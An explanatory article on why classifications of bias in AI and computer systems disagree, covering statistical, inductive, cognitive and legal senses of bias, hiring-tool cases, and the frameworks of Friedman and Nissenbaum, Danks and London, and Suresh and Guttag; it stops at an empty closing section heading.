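# Why classifications of AI model bias disagree, and what is known about how bias arises

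## The meanings of bias and the parts of a model's training

Bias in artificial intelligence (AI) is a systematic skew in what an AI model produces, or in the data, assumptions and human decisions behind it. A model is a program that turns an input into an output using stored numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted to fit examples. The word "bias" covers stereotyped descriptions of people, higher error rates for some groups and lopsided samples of data, as well as mathematical properties that harm nobody. Researchers have published classifications of bias since 1996, and these conflict partly because the word came into the subject from statistics, machine learning, psychology and law.

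An experimental recruiting tool at Amazon is relevant to all four fields. In *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters that a team had worked since 2014 on programs that rated job applicants from one to five stars. The programs learned from CVs that Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men. They marked down CVs that contained the word "women's" (as in "women's chess club captain") and graduates of two all-women's colleges, and they favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which male engineers used more often. Amazon neutralised those particular terms, but nobody could guarantee that others would not have the same effect, and the company disbanded the team by early 2017. Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its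 recommendations.

Newer models often favor women instead. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave thirteen language models (models that produce text) 48,048 pairs of candidate profiles that differed only in the candidate's gender, and asked whether to call each candidate for a phone screen. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, picked men more often by 1.92 percentage points. Of the twelve models from 2024 or later, ten picked women more often, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no clear difference. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) also describes higher scores for women as widespread, though it cites work by Sivakaminathan and Musi in which ChatGPT's ratings reflected the masculine framing of some job advertisements.

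### Statistical bias

A statistician who called Amazon's tool biased would be making a claim about its errors. Bias in this sense belongs to an estimator, a procedure that turns a sample of data into a guess at some unknown quantity. Draw many samples, run the procedure on each, and average the guesses. The bias is the distance from that average to the truth:

bias = E[estimate] − true value

Here E is the expected value, the average over all the samples one might have drawn. An unbiased estimator can be wrong on every sample, as long as its errors average to zero.

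Bias is also only one part of the error. Write f(x) for the true value in case x, f̂(x) for the estimate, and y for the outcome somebody actually records, which scatters around f(x). A Brown University course handout, *Bias-Variance Decomposition Theorem*, derives the standard result:

E[(f̂(x) − y)²] = (E[f̂(x)] − f(x))² + E[(f̂(x) − E[f̂(x)])²] + E[(f(x) − y)²]

Expected squared error equals squared bias plus variance plus noise. Variance is how much the model's guesses change from one training sample to the next, and noise is scatter in the outcomes that no model could remove. Adding and subtracting the average guess inside the squared error, then expanding the square, separates squared bias from variance. The cross term vanishes because deviations from an average have a mean of zero.

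Suppose a candidate deserves 4.0 stars and, for simplicity, that only four training samples are possible. Two imaginary tools score the candidate as follows.

| Tool | Scores from the four samples | Average | Bias | Squared bias | Variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0, 3.2, 3.4, 3.6 | 3.3 | −0.7 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| B | 3.0, 3.2, 4.8, 5.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

If the candidate's manager would record 3.8 stars half the time and 4.2 the other half, noise adds 0.04 to both sums. Tool B is unbiased but still does worse. This is why statisticians often accept some bias in exchange for a larger cut in variance.

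Statistical bias depends on what counts as the "true value". If Amazon's tool was estimating which applicants the company's recruiters would have picked, its low scores for women may have been fairly accurate, and a statistician might find little bias in it. If it was estimating who would do the job well, the same scores could be badly biased. An average can also hide opposite errors for different groups. If a tool overrates every man by half a star and underrates every woman by half a star, its average error is zero in a pool with equal numbers of each.

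### Inductive bias

To an engineer, some bias is necessary, because a model without any could not learn. Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist then at Rutgers University, made this argument in a 1980 technical report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. Gordon and desJardins (1995) quote his definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from agreement with the training examples. Engineers now usually call this "inductive bias" to distinguish it from other kinds.

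The need for it follows from a fact that Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, put at the start of their account of learning: infinitely many functions fit any given data set perfectly, and most of them are useless on new data. Take two past applicants, one with one year of experience and two stars, the other with two years and three stars. The line "stars = years + 1" fits both, and gives four stars for three years. But so does

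stars = years + 1 + c × (years − 1) × (years − 2)

for any number c whatever, since the last term is zero for both applicants. At three years this formula gives 4 + 2c, which can be anything. The two examples cannot settle the matter, and more examples would only call for a longer last term.

Limiting the possibilities to a finite number does not help. If each CV is described by three yes-or-no facts, there are eight possible CVs and 256 possible rules for accepting or rejecting them. After a learner has seen the right answers for six of the eight CVs, four rules still fit. For each unseen CV, two of those rules accept it and two reject it. Unless the learner favours some rules over others, such as simpler rules or rules that treat similar CVs alike, it can only guess.

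Engineers build in the preference by choosing a set of allowed functions, such as straight lines or neural networks of a certain design. Training then searches this set for the function with the smallest loss, often the sum of squared differences between outputs and correct answers. According to Hellström and colleagues, if the set is too large, training picks a function that follows accidents in the data (overfitting), and if it is too small, even the best function fits poorly (underfitting). A narrower set also tends to raise squared statistical bias and lower variance. Inductive bias, which is a preference built into the learning method, can therefore affect statistical bias, which is an average error in the output, but the two are distinct.

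An engineer would therefore ask which preferences the designers of Amazon's tool chose. Dastin reported that the programs weighed about 50,000 terms from past CVs. If a design treats each term as a separate piece of evidence, the word "women's" can count against an applicant whatever else the CV contains. Engineers also use "bias" in an unrelated sense, for the constant that a model adds to a weighted sum of its inputs. A large model can contain many of these constants without any of them having to do with fairness.

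### Cognitive bias and prejudice

Psychologists use "cognitive bias" for a systematic departure from a standard of rational judgment, and they first studied it in people. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now 2017 Report* (2017) credits Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who wrote the 1974 article *Judgment under Uncertainty*, with first identifying these biases and mental shortcuts. One of the report's examples is a taxi driver who sets a round earnings target and stops work after reaching it. Such a driver goes home early on the busiest days, when another hour would earn the most.

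A psychologist looking at the recruiting tool might start with the people whose judgments it learned from. Emory and Grossman (2026), in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI ‘Bias’ for Legal Practice*, give a parallel from law firms, where junior lawyers label documents as relevant or irrelevant to a case. When almost every document in a batch is irrelevant, they tend to mark some as relevant anyway, because finding nothing feels like not doing the job. A model trained on those labels learns the same error. It is harder to say whether a model can have cognitive biases of its own. Abeba Birhane warns in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on algorithmic bias that tests designed for human minds, such as the implicit association test, can mislead when researchers apply them uncritically to algorithms.

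In everyday and legal language, bias means prejudice. The AI Now Institute describes it as judgment based on preconceived notions rather than an impartial look at the facts. American employment law has two tests for it, neither of which involves E[estimate]. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits disparate treatment, such as refusing to hire somebody because of their sex. It also prohibits disparate impact, where a hiring practice falls harder on one group and the employer cannot show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. A plaintiff can also win a disparate impact case by pointing to a suitable alternative practice that the employer refuses to adopt.

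The legal and statistical senses of bias can conflict. If tool A underrated all women by 0.7 stars, adding 0.7 stars to every woman's score would remove its statistical bias. But Title VII also forbids employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests on the basis of sex, so the correction would be unlawful if a court treated the star rating as such a test.

Lawyers also disagree with one another. In June 2026 the US Justice Department issued an opinion that the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, are unconstitutional because they make employers liable for unequal outcomes regardless of likely intent. The opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims (*DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, National Law Review, 2026). The same month,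 a federal judge let California-law claims proceed in a proposed class action over the AI hiring tools of Workday, a software company, according to Law360 (*Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*).

AI researchers often use "social bias" to mean that a model treats or portrays social groups unequally, whether or not anybody intended it. The test by Gao and colleagues measures this directly, without needing a true value for comparison. If gender has no bearing on how well a person would do the job, two different average scores for the same CVs cannot both be right, so the model must also be statistically biased about at least one group.

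Even for social bias alone, whether a model seems biased depends on what it is asked. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave CVs to older models, including Llama 2 and GPT-4, and asked whether to hire the candidate, how qualified the candidate was and what salary to offer. Across all the models, women were 14.46% more likely to be hired than men with the same CV, and they were rated as more qualified in almost every test. Yet most of the models offered women lower salaries, with an overall gap of under three cents on the dollar. Gerszberg and colleagues score bias as one minus the p-value, where the p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large by chance if gender had no effect. This measure is questionable because, with enough CVs, even a trivial gap scores close to 1. Gao's percentage points at least show the size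 of the gap.

### What a taxonomy needs

A taxonomy is a classification that divides a subject into named kinds. A good one sorts by a single question, called its principle of division, and puts every case in exactly one kind. Sorting a library into French books, hardbacks and long books breaks these rules. It mixes language, binding and length, puts a long French hardback in all three kinds, and leaves out a short English paperback.

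Lists of biases can go wrong in this way. Emory and Grossman distinguish "positive-tendency" bias (a useful lean towards intended results, as when autocorrect prefers "the" to "teh"), statistical bias and discriminatory bias. They also say that discriminatory bias is a type of tendency bias and is always statistical. So the kinds overlap, and they are based on different criteria: whether a lean is useful, whether an output is accurate, and whether a group suffers. Their list works well enough as the glossary for judges and lawyers they set out to write, but the claim that discriminatory bias is always statistical is doubtful. A tool that perfectly predicts a prejudiced recruiter's choices makes no statistical error about those choices.

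Inconsistent names also make classifications hard to compare. When a data set holds too many or too few cases from some part of a population, the problem is usually called sampling bias, but Hellström and colleagues found other writers calling it selection bias or population bias. Two classifications may therefore use different names for the same bias, or one name for different biases. Authors also disagree about whether something must be unfair to count as bias. Finally, biases can reasonably be classified in several ways, including by where they enter, whom they harm and which standard they violate.

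### How developers make a model

Classifying biases by where they enter a model requires some knowledge of how developers make one. Developers first collect data, which would be CVs for a tool like Amazon's and a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, for a language model. They then discard some of it. Birhane notes in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that filters which delete pages containing blocklisted words have removed a disproportionate amount of text by and about minority groups.

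Labelling comes next for many models. People attach the right answer to each example, such as "approve" or "reject" for a loan application, or developers take the answers from past decisions. A language model needs no labels for pre-training, the first and longest stage of its training, because the text already contains the answers. The model predicts the next piece of a passage, and the training procedure compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right continuation more likely. It repeats this over the whole collection.

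Post-training is the later stages of training, which turn a text predictor into a model that follows instructions and behaves as its developers want. Human judgment typically shapes the model again here, as people write sample answers or choose the better of two answers. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the ones they wrote or chose more likely.

Developers then evaluate the model on test questions. The choice of measure matters because a single accuracy figure can hide failure on a small group. A tool that judges 95% of 90 men and 60% of 10 women correctly is 91.5% accurate overall. In deployment, the last stage, a builder puts the model in a product and writes instructions for it. Those instructions can change the results. When Gerszberg and colleagues asked their models to give reasons, the models became 15% to 40% less likely to hire anybody.

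Researchers use checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at particular points in its training, to find out when a bias appears. They also vary the random seed, the number that determines the random parts of a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Two runs on the same data with different seeds can produce somewhat different models.

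## The first classifications of bias in computer systems, 1996 to 2017

When the computer scientist Batya Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum published *Bias in Computer Systems* in 1996, most programs followed rules that people had written by hand. Friedman and Nissenbaum examined 17 systems from banking, commerce, computer science, education, medicine and law, mostly through published accounts. They classified each instance of bias by its origin, as preexisting, technical or emergent. Researchers still use these terms, though not always with the same meanings.

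Friedman and Nissenbaum used "bias" in a deliberately narrow sense. *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman, Brok and colleagues, 1996), a report on a workshop about their framework, acknowledges that bias in general just means "slant" and can be morally harmless. But it calls a computer system biased only if the system systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. Discrimination is unfair if it denies someone an opportunity or a good, or gives them an undesirable outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. In Friedman and Nissenbaum's example, a program that rates credit applicants is biased if it gives low ratings to people with ethnic surnames, but not if it gives low ratings to people who consistently fail to pay their bills, since a lender has good reason to avoid them.

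Friedman and Nissenbaum do not count unfairness as bias unless it follows a pattern. Suppose a random glitch corrupts one credit record, and the applicant happens to have an ethnic surname. The resulting low rating is unfair, but the glitch is no more likely to affect people with such surnames than anyone else. Friedman and Nissenbaum would call this program prone to error, but not biased.

A pattern without unfairness does not count either, even when people die. Their example is the Patriot, an American missile system that failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in February 1991. In GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), auditors at the US General Accounting Office traced the failure to the system's clock, which counted tenths of a second. The computer had to convert this count into seconds, but one tenth has no exact binary form, and the computer's registers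 held only 24 bits. Each tenth therefore lost about 0.000000095 seconds. The battery had been running for 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths:

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

The error shifted the radar's search area for the Scud by 687 metres. The missile hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The error was systematic, since it grew steadily the longer the system ran, but it did not single anybody out on unreasonable grounds.

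### Preexisting, technical and emergent bias

Preexisting bias exists in society, or in the people who commission and design a system, independently of the system and usually before it is built. One of the 17 systems was a program that turned the British Nationality Act into logical rules. Under the Act, a woman was the mother of all her children, but a man was the father only of his legitimate ones. The child of an unmarried couple therefore had a British parent if the mother was British, but not if only the father was. The program reproduced the law correctly, including this bias. Designers can also add biases of their own without noticing. John Thomas, one of the workshop's organisers, bought a computer adventure game with his daughter in mind, and found that players could choose to be a thief, a magician or a warrior, all of them male.

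Technical bias comes from a system's technical design, including small screens, faulty random-number generators and attempts to express vague human concepts as numbers. Friedman and Nissenbaum's main example is the airline reservation system, which travel agents used to find and book flights. US regulators explained in the Department of Transportation's *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)* (1997) that a screen had room for about seven lines, and that agents were most likely to book the first flight listed, partly just because it came first. Travel agencies sold about 70% of all airline tickets. Airlines owned the systems. The parent company of American Airlines owned Sabre, the largest, and United and several other airlines owned Apollo. Before regulation, every airline-owned system favoured its owner's flights.

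In 1984 regulators banned ranking flights by airline. Several system owners then found criteria that did not mention any airline but still favoured their own flights. One criterion put "on-line" connections, where passengers change planes but stay with the same airline, above connections between two airlines. At Denver, United's hub, Frontier Airlines flew jets in competition with a commuter airline that flew turboprops under United's code. Apollo treated a trip on the commuter airline and then United as a single-airline connection, and a trip on Frontier and then United as a two-airline one. It therefore listed Frontier's faster jets lower, and Frontier complained that many agents never learned of them.

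Friedman and Nissenbaum class such displays as technical bias, because the small screen makes the ranking so important. One could equally call them a preexisting bias that worked through technical means, because the owners wanted to outsell their rivals before the screens existed, and at least one owner knew how a ranking could affect its flights. American had asked for rival systems to give less weight to total travel time. The Department of Transportation linked this request to internal documents showing that ranking by travel time tended to push American's flights down.

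Emergent bias appears only once people use a system, typically some time after its designers have finished. It can arise because society's knowledge or values have changed, or because the users are not the people the designers expected. Friedman and colleagues give the example of American educational software that rewards competition between players, which can put students from a culture that prefers cooperation at a disadvantage. Word processors modelled on typewriters are similarly awkward for people from countries that never used typewriters.

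The three categories roughly correspond to before, during and after design, but a single bias can have causes at all three points. The philosopher Catherine Stinson (2022) makes this criticism in *Fuck the Algorithm* with the example of Street Bump, a smartphone app that detects bumps during car rides and reports them to help a city decide which roads to repair. Smartphones were more common in wealthy neighbourhoods, so repairs went there. Stinson points out that this could be preexisting bias (wealth was already unequal), technical bias (the app needs a certain kind of phone) or emergent bias (the designers misjudged who would use it). She concludes that the 1996 scheme is a good start but not fine-grained enough.

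At the workshop, Eric Brok, a co-author of the report, instead proposed separating bias in how a system treats its users, such as a voting machine that short people struggle to read, from bias in its content, such as a skewed list of candidates. Other participants found ambiguities in that distinction too.

### Bias as deviation from a standard

Danks and London, two philosophers at Carnegie Mellon University, defined bias more broadly in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (2017), as "deviation from a standard". The standard may be statistical, moral or legal, among others, and the same thing can meet one standard and deviate from another. In the figures they cite, women were 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both figures differ from the share of women in the population, so both professions are statistically biased under this definition. Whether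 either is morally biased depends on what a fair distribution of jobs would be, and on why so few women work in one and so few men in the other.

Danks and London then list five sources of bias in self-driving cars and other autonomous systems. Training data bias comes from the examples a system learns from. A car trained only in Pittsburgh may learn local driving customs, which makes it biased if its makers intend it for the whole United States, but not if they intend it for Pittsburgh.

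Algorithmic focus bias comes from which information a system uses or ignores. When the law forbids using a characteristic that helps predict an outcome, the designer has to choose between two biases, because using the characteristic deviates from the legal standard and ignoring it deviates from the statistical one.

Algorithmic processing bias comes from the method itself, and designers often want it. They may choose a statistically biased estimator because it has lower variance, as with the imaginary tool A that rated job candidates. Danks and London also imagine an autonomous weapon with a module that stops it from firing near a UNESCO-protected site. The module makes the weapon less likely to achieve its military goal but more likely to act morally.

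Transfer context bias arises when people use a system outside the setting it was made for, such as when someone takes an American self-driving car to the United Kingdom, where people drive on the left. Danks and London admit that this is hard to distinguish from training data bias, since the same failure would fall into that category if the makers had intended the car for the whole world.

Finally, interpretation bias arises when a user, or another part of the system, misinterprets an output. For example, an automated surveillance system might give each person a "surveillance value" that measures uncertainty about that person's identity. If another component uses it as the probability that the person is doing something wrong, the system will watch the wrong people.

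Danks and London say that these sources can overlap and that their list may not be complete. Unlike the 1996 scheme, theirs separates the source of a bias from the standard it violates. Their five sources and three standards give fifteen combinations, and they would call a deviation in any of them a bias. Friedman and Nissenbaum call a system biased only if it is unfair, and then classify the bias by its source.

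### Three cases under both definitions

A school case from Stinson helps compare the two schemes. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area assigned children studying online to virtual classes in alphabetical order. The boards were slow to hire enough teachers, and the classes at the end of the alphabet waited an extra two weeks. Most of the children whose surnames began with Z were Chinese-Canadian. The two definitions give the following results for this case, the airline displays and the Patriot.

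| Case | Friedman and Nissenbaum | Danks and London |
|---|---|---|
| Airline displays that favour single-airline connections | Biased if the preference is unfair to other airlines; technical, arguably preexisting | Processing bias by the standard of fair competition; perhaps none by the standard of what most travellers want |
| Patriot clock error | Not biased | Statistical bias from processing, and arguably from transfer context |
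| Toronto online classes | Biased; technical or emergent | Focus bias by a moral standard, since surname should not decide who waits |

The schemes disagree most clearly about the Patriot. Under Danks and London's definition, the deviation of its clock from the true time is enough to make it biased. The army had also used the system outside its intended context. According to the GAO, its designers expected it to run for a few hours at a time in Europe, against much slower targets than Scuds.

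Alphabetical seating also shows how much the 1996 definition depends on outcomes. Stinson once supervised an exam in a hall where all but one of about 80 students with surnames in Z were Asian. The hall had the same desks and lighting as the others, so the seating disadvantaged no one. Friedman and Nissenbaum would not call it biased, while Danks and London could still say that it deviated from a random mix of students, but that the deviation did not matter.

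### Whether bias is wrong by definition

The first disagreement between classifications was therefore about whether bias has to be wrong. Friedman and Nissenbaum said it does, which fits their purpose. They wanted freedom from bias to be a test of a system's quality, alongside reliability, accuracy and efficiency, and that makes sense only if bias is a fault. Danks and London's definition includes some deviations that are improvements, so nobody could reasonably demand a system free of everything it covers. A moral definition is also closer to what most people mean when they complain about bias, and an engineer can't answer a charge of discrimination by saying that every estimator has some bias.

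A drawback is that nobody can show that a system is biased without first deciding what is fair. US regulators took years over this question with the airline displays, whose owners could say throughout that they were giving customers what they preferred. In 1992 the regulators declined to restrict the displays' preference for single-airline connections, partly because travellers generally like to stay with one airline. In 1997 they required each system to offer at least one display without this preference, reasoning that it could exaggerate what travellers wanted and put smaller airlines at a disadvantage. The Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) scrapped most of the rules for these systems and kept the ban on display bias only for a short transition.

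Judging fairness can also require facts that designers do not have. Another of the 17 systems was the National Resident Matching Program, which assigns new doctors to American hospitals. Its algorithm searched for a stable matching, in which no doctor and hospital would both rather have each other than the match they got. More than one stable matching can exist. Suppose Ann prefers hospital 1 and Ben prefers hospital 2, but hospital 1 prefers Ben and hospital 2 prefers Ann. Giving both doctors their first choice is stable, because neither hospital's preferred doctor wants to move. Giving both hospitals their first choice is stable too. The program's algorithm favoured the hospitals in such conflicts.

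After two years of controversy, the matching program voted to replace its old algorithm, which favoured hospitals, with one that favours applicants (Roth and Peranson, 1997, *The Effects of the Change in the NRMP Matching Algorithm*). The old algorithm's preference for hospitals can have changed few placements, however. Roth and Peranson later reported in *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians* that the set of stable matchings was "surprisingly small", because each applicant interviews for only a small fraction of the jobs. The old rule looks clearly and systematically unfair, but by the 1996 definition it was unfair to a few doctors at most, and nobody could have learned that by reading the rule alone.

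A neutral definition lets people describe a deviation before they decide whether it is bad. Danks and London describe a program that allocates healthcare and will therefore affect the future population's health. If the present distribution of care is unjust, the program's developers might deliberately train it on data that show a fairer one. This would introduce a statistical bias in order to avoid a moral one. People can also disagree about the moral standard. A self-driving car that gives extra weight to its passengers' lives is biased if all lives should count equally, but not if a car may put its passengers first. Danks and London conclude that simply calling an algorithm biased is uninformative, because it leaves out the standard, the source and the size of the deviation.

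Their own definition is only as clear as the standard it uses, however, and they do not always specify one. They measure the bias of the autonomous weapon against what a "neutral" algorithm might have done, but every learning method needs some inductive bias, so it is hard to know what that algorithm would be. The definition also does not limit which standards count, and almost anything deviates from some standard. Critics took up this weakness in the 2020s.

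The dispute is partly about how to use the word "bias". Danks and London could describe everything in the 1996 paper as a systematic deviation from a moral standard, and Friedman and Nissenbaum knew that statisticians use the word neutrally. But the definition affects what a list of biases contains. Danks and London's position is stronger, at least for classification, because someone who counts only unfair deviations as bias still has to say what they deviate from.

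### Systems that learn from data

Most of the 1996 systems could be biased only through rules that people had chosen, and a careful reader could usually find those rules. Friedman and colleagues wrote that designers can almost always identify preexisting and technical bias when they create or introduce a system. Designers can't identify bias as reliably in a program that learns from data. Amazon's recruiting tool, for instance, marked down résumés containing the word "women's" although nobody had written a rule to do so.

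Learning has also changed what "preexisting" means. In 1996, preexisting bias meant bias in society or in the designers. *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024) reuses the three categories, but defines preexisting bias as bias in the data a language model was trained on. In another of the survey's examples, a reviewer who dislikes certain dialects ranks answers written in them lower, and the model learns to do the same. This is preexisting bias in the 1996 sense, but it fits the newer definition only if the reviewer's rankings count as training data.

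Dobbe, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making*, divide technical bias in machine learning systems into four parts. Measurement bias can arise when developers turn the world into data. For example, when Netflix replaced one-to-five-star ratings with "likes", it recorded less about what each viewer thought. Modelling bias comes from the choice of features and of the functions the model can learn. Label bias comes from using a stand-in for the real outcome, such as arrests in place of crimes. Optimization bias covers the effects of choosing which errors to reduce; a court's risk tool that wrongly flags fewer harmless people may miss more dangerous ones.

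The biggest change is to emergent bias. In the 1996 examples, the world changes while the program stays the same, but a program that keeps learning can change the world and then learn from the result. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but police records show 11 arrests in one and 10 in the other. A program sends the only patrol to the district with more arrests, and the patrol makes one arrest a day there. After ten days the records show 21 arrests against 10, which looks like strong evidence for a difference in crime that does not exist. Dobbe and colleagues argue that people can find such feedback loops only by studying a system together with its surroundings. Yet Simon, Wong and Rieder (2020) report in *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* that critics found research on fairness in machine learning was still concentrating on preexisting bias.

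Danks and London wrote about systems that learn, but they assumed that each had an intended use. Without an intended use, there is no way to tell transfer context bias from training data bias. This is a problem for a general-purpose language model, which people may ask to rank CVs, explain a diagnosis or write a poem. Their scheme also has no separate category for data that accurately record an unequal world. Such data are biased by a moral standard but not by a statistical one, and the lists that followed called this problem historical bias.

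## Lists of bias by stage of development, 2019 to 2021

In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (2021), Harini Suresh and John Guttag, computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), classify biases by the stage of a model's development at which they arise, from collecting data to using the finished product. Their list, which they built up over three years, begins with historical bias. Two other groups of researchers drew on early versions of the list and arrived at quite different classifications.

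Suresh and Guttag were responding to the common explanation that a model behaves badly because its "data is biased". They think this is often true but too vague to act on, since it hides the many human choices behind the data and leaves out problems that arise after the data is produced. Their categories are sources of harm. The harm may be allocative (withholding resources or opportunities from a group) or representational (stereotyping, demeaning or erasing it). They call these sources "biases" mainly because earlier writers had, and they admit that the word already has too many meanings.

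### Seven sources of harm

Historical bias arises when data accurately reflect an unequal world. It affects word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words and that a program learns from large amounts of text. Embeddings associate "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men, and those trained on text from one decade reflect that decade's stereotypes. Chatbots and translation programs that use embeddings can repeat these stereotypes.

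Representation bias arises when the data contain too few examples of some group for the model to work well on it. Sometimes developers sample the wrong population, such as people in Boston for a tool that will be used in Indianapolis. But even a sample that accurately reflects the population can contain too few people from a small group. If 5% of adults under 40 are pregnant, a representative sample of 1,000 includes only about 50 pregnant people. About 45% of the 1.2 million labelled images in ImageNet came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. A model trained on ImageNet was significantly worse at recognising subjects such as bridegrooms in pictures from Pakistan or India.

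Measurement bias comes from features and labels that are poor stand-ins for what they are meant to measure. A college that wants to predict which students will succeed may use their grade average, which misses other kinds of success. A stand-in can also be less accurate for some groups than for others. Suppose workers make 100 mistakes at each of two factories, but inspectors catch 80 at one and 40 at the other. The records make the first factory look twice as careless, and managers who believe them may inspect it even more closely.

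Aggregation bias arises when developers use a single model for groups in which the same input means different things. Researchers who studied tweets by gang-involved young people in Chicago hired members of the community to interpret them. Some phrases that would sound aggressive elsewhere turned out to be lyrics by a local rapper, which a model trained on all of Twitter would misclassify. Including equal numbers of people from each group doesn't solve this problem. If higher test results mean higher risk in one group and, to the same degree, lower risk in another group of the same size, the best single straight line for both groups is flat and doesn't show the trend in either.

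Learning bias arises when training choices widen the differences in a model's performance across examples. For example, some training methods protect privacy by limiting what a model can reveal about any individual in its data. They also reduce the influence of rare examples, so the model does worse on underrepresented groups. Shrinking a model to save memory can have a similar effect, because the smaller model keeps information about the most frequent features and loses the rest. Hellström and colleagues use "learning bias" differently, as another name for inductive bias.

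Evaluation bias arises when the test data do not represent the people the model will be used on. Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% of the images in Adience and 4.4% in IJB-A, two common sets of test images for facial analysis. A program that misjudged every dark-skinned woman in IJB-A and nobody else would still score 95.6%. Evaluation bias can affect many models at once because developers compete for high scores on the same tests.

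Deployment bias is a mismatch between the problem a model was built to solve and how people use it. For example, some tools were built to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, but courts have used them to help decide how long a sentence should be. Developers may also test a tool as if it worked alone, when a judge reads its output and may trust it too much.

### From five sources to seven

The first version of the framework, from January 2019, had five sources of bias: historical, representation, measurement, aggregation and evaluation. Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues (2019) used these five that August in *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning*. A later version added deployment bias, and course notes in the University at Buffalo's *Taking society into account* list all six. In February 2021 the blog *What I Read* (2021) quoted an abstract that still referred to "six distinct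 categories". MIT OpenCourseWare (2026) dates a teaching case by Suresh and Guttag, *Understanding Potential Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, to summer 2021. By then the framework had seven sources, including learning bias, and the conference paper followed in October.

Deployment bias extended the list to how people use a model's output. Learning bias probably came last because the research behind it was new. The finding about privacy appeared in 2019, the same year as the first version. Aggregation bias, the other source that concerns the model itself, comes from assuming that one model can suit everyone, not from the training objective.

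This growth is direct evidence that the earlier lists were incomplete. The six-source abstract described categories "spanning the data generation and machine learning pipeline", yet none covered a training method that sacrifices rare examples. Some of the growth may just be finer division, since a small model's failures on rare faces could fit under representation bias. But judges' misuse of sound predictions, which did not begin between 2019 and 2021, had no obvious place among the original five.

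Suresh and Guttag's list of seven biases may be incomplete. They describe a stage between testing and deployment, in which developers turn a model's scores into decisions, but they name no bias for it. Hellström and colleagues call one problem that can arise there "uncertainty bias". Suppose a bank's model would approve two applicants, one with 95% confidence and the other, who belongs to a group with less data, with 85%. If the bank requires 90%, only the first applicant gets a loan. The definitions of learning bias and deployment bias could be stretched to cover this, but neither clearly does.

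### Why the category affects the remedy

Suresh and Guttag use two imaginary cases to argue for their distinctions. A medical researcher trains a model on hospital records to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women than in men. She suspects that the records contain too few women who had heart attacks, so she adds more and retrains the model, which then performs better for women. Her co-worker is building a model that predicts which applicants would make good lab technicians, using CVs and human ratings of earlier candidates. The model rates women as suitable much less often than men. He also adds many more women to the data, but the model's predictions don't change.

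The heart attack model suffered from representation bias, and the hiring model from measurement bias. The ratings were meant to measure how good the candidates were, but the raters favoured men. More ratings from the same source would have the same bias. Suppose the raters give every woman half a star too little, and that individual ratings otherwise vary with a standard deviation of one star. With 100 women in the data, chance will typically move their average by about 0.1 stars. With 10,000 women, it will move it by about 0.01. The average varies much less in the larger sample but is still half a star too low, so the model learns the unjustified penalty more precisely.

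Suresh and Guttag also express this as a series of functions. X and Y are the true qualities of a whole population, such as candidates' skills (X) and how well they would do the job (Y). A function s selects the people who end up in the data. A function r turns X into the recorded features X′, and t turns Y into the recorded labels Y′. Training produces a model f that predicts Y′ from X′, a function k measures how well f does, and a function h turns its prediction into a decision. Collecting data on more women changes s, so it would not fix the hiring model, whose problem is in t.

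| Source | Where the problem lies | A possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | The world that the data record, X and Y | Deliberately sample some cases more than others |
| Representation | The choice of population, or s | Collect more examples of the missing group |
| Measurement | r and t | Change the labels or how people assign them |
| Aggregation | The assumption that X′ predicts Y′ in the same way for everyone | Let the model treat groups differently |
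| Learning | How training chooses f | Change what training optimises |
| Evaluation | k, or the test data | Report results by group, or build a better test |
| Deployment | h | Help users judge how far to trust the output |

The remedies can conflict. People often try to make a model fair by preventing its predictions from depending on group membership, but Suresh and Guttag say this is unlikely to fix aggregation bias, which arises because the model ignores real differences between groups. They don't offer a checklist because it might suggest that a complete set of solutions exists.

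The two cases are illustrations rather than experiments, and more data solves the problem in the first only if the hospital's labels are accurate. Doctors miss some conditions more often in certain groups. If they had missed many women's heart attacks, the records would describe those women as healthy, and adding more such records would train the model to miss heart attacks in women too. Its scores might even improve, because the test data would contain the same mistakes. Suresh and Guttag acknowledge that collecting more data helps only if the features and labels are already acceptable.

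### Bias as a loop between data, algorithms and users

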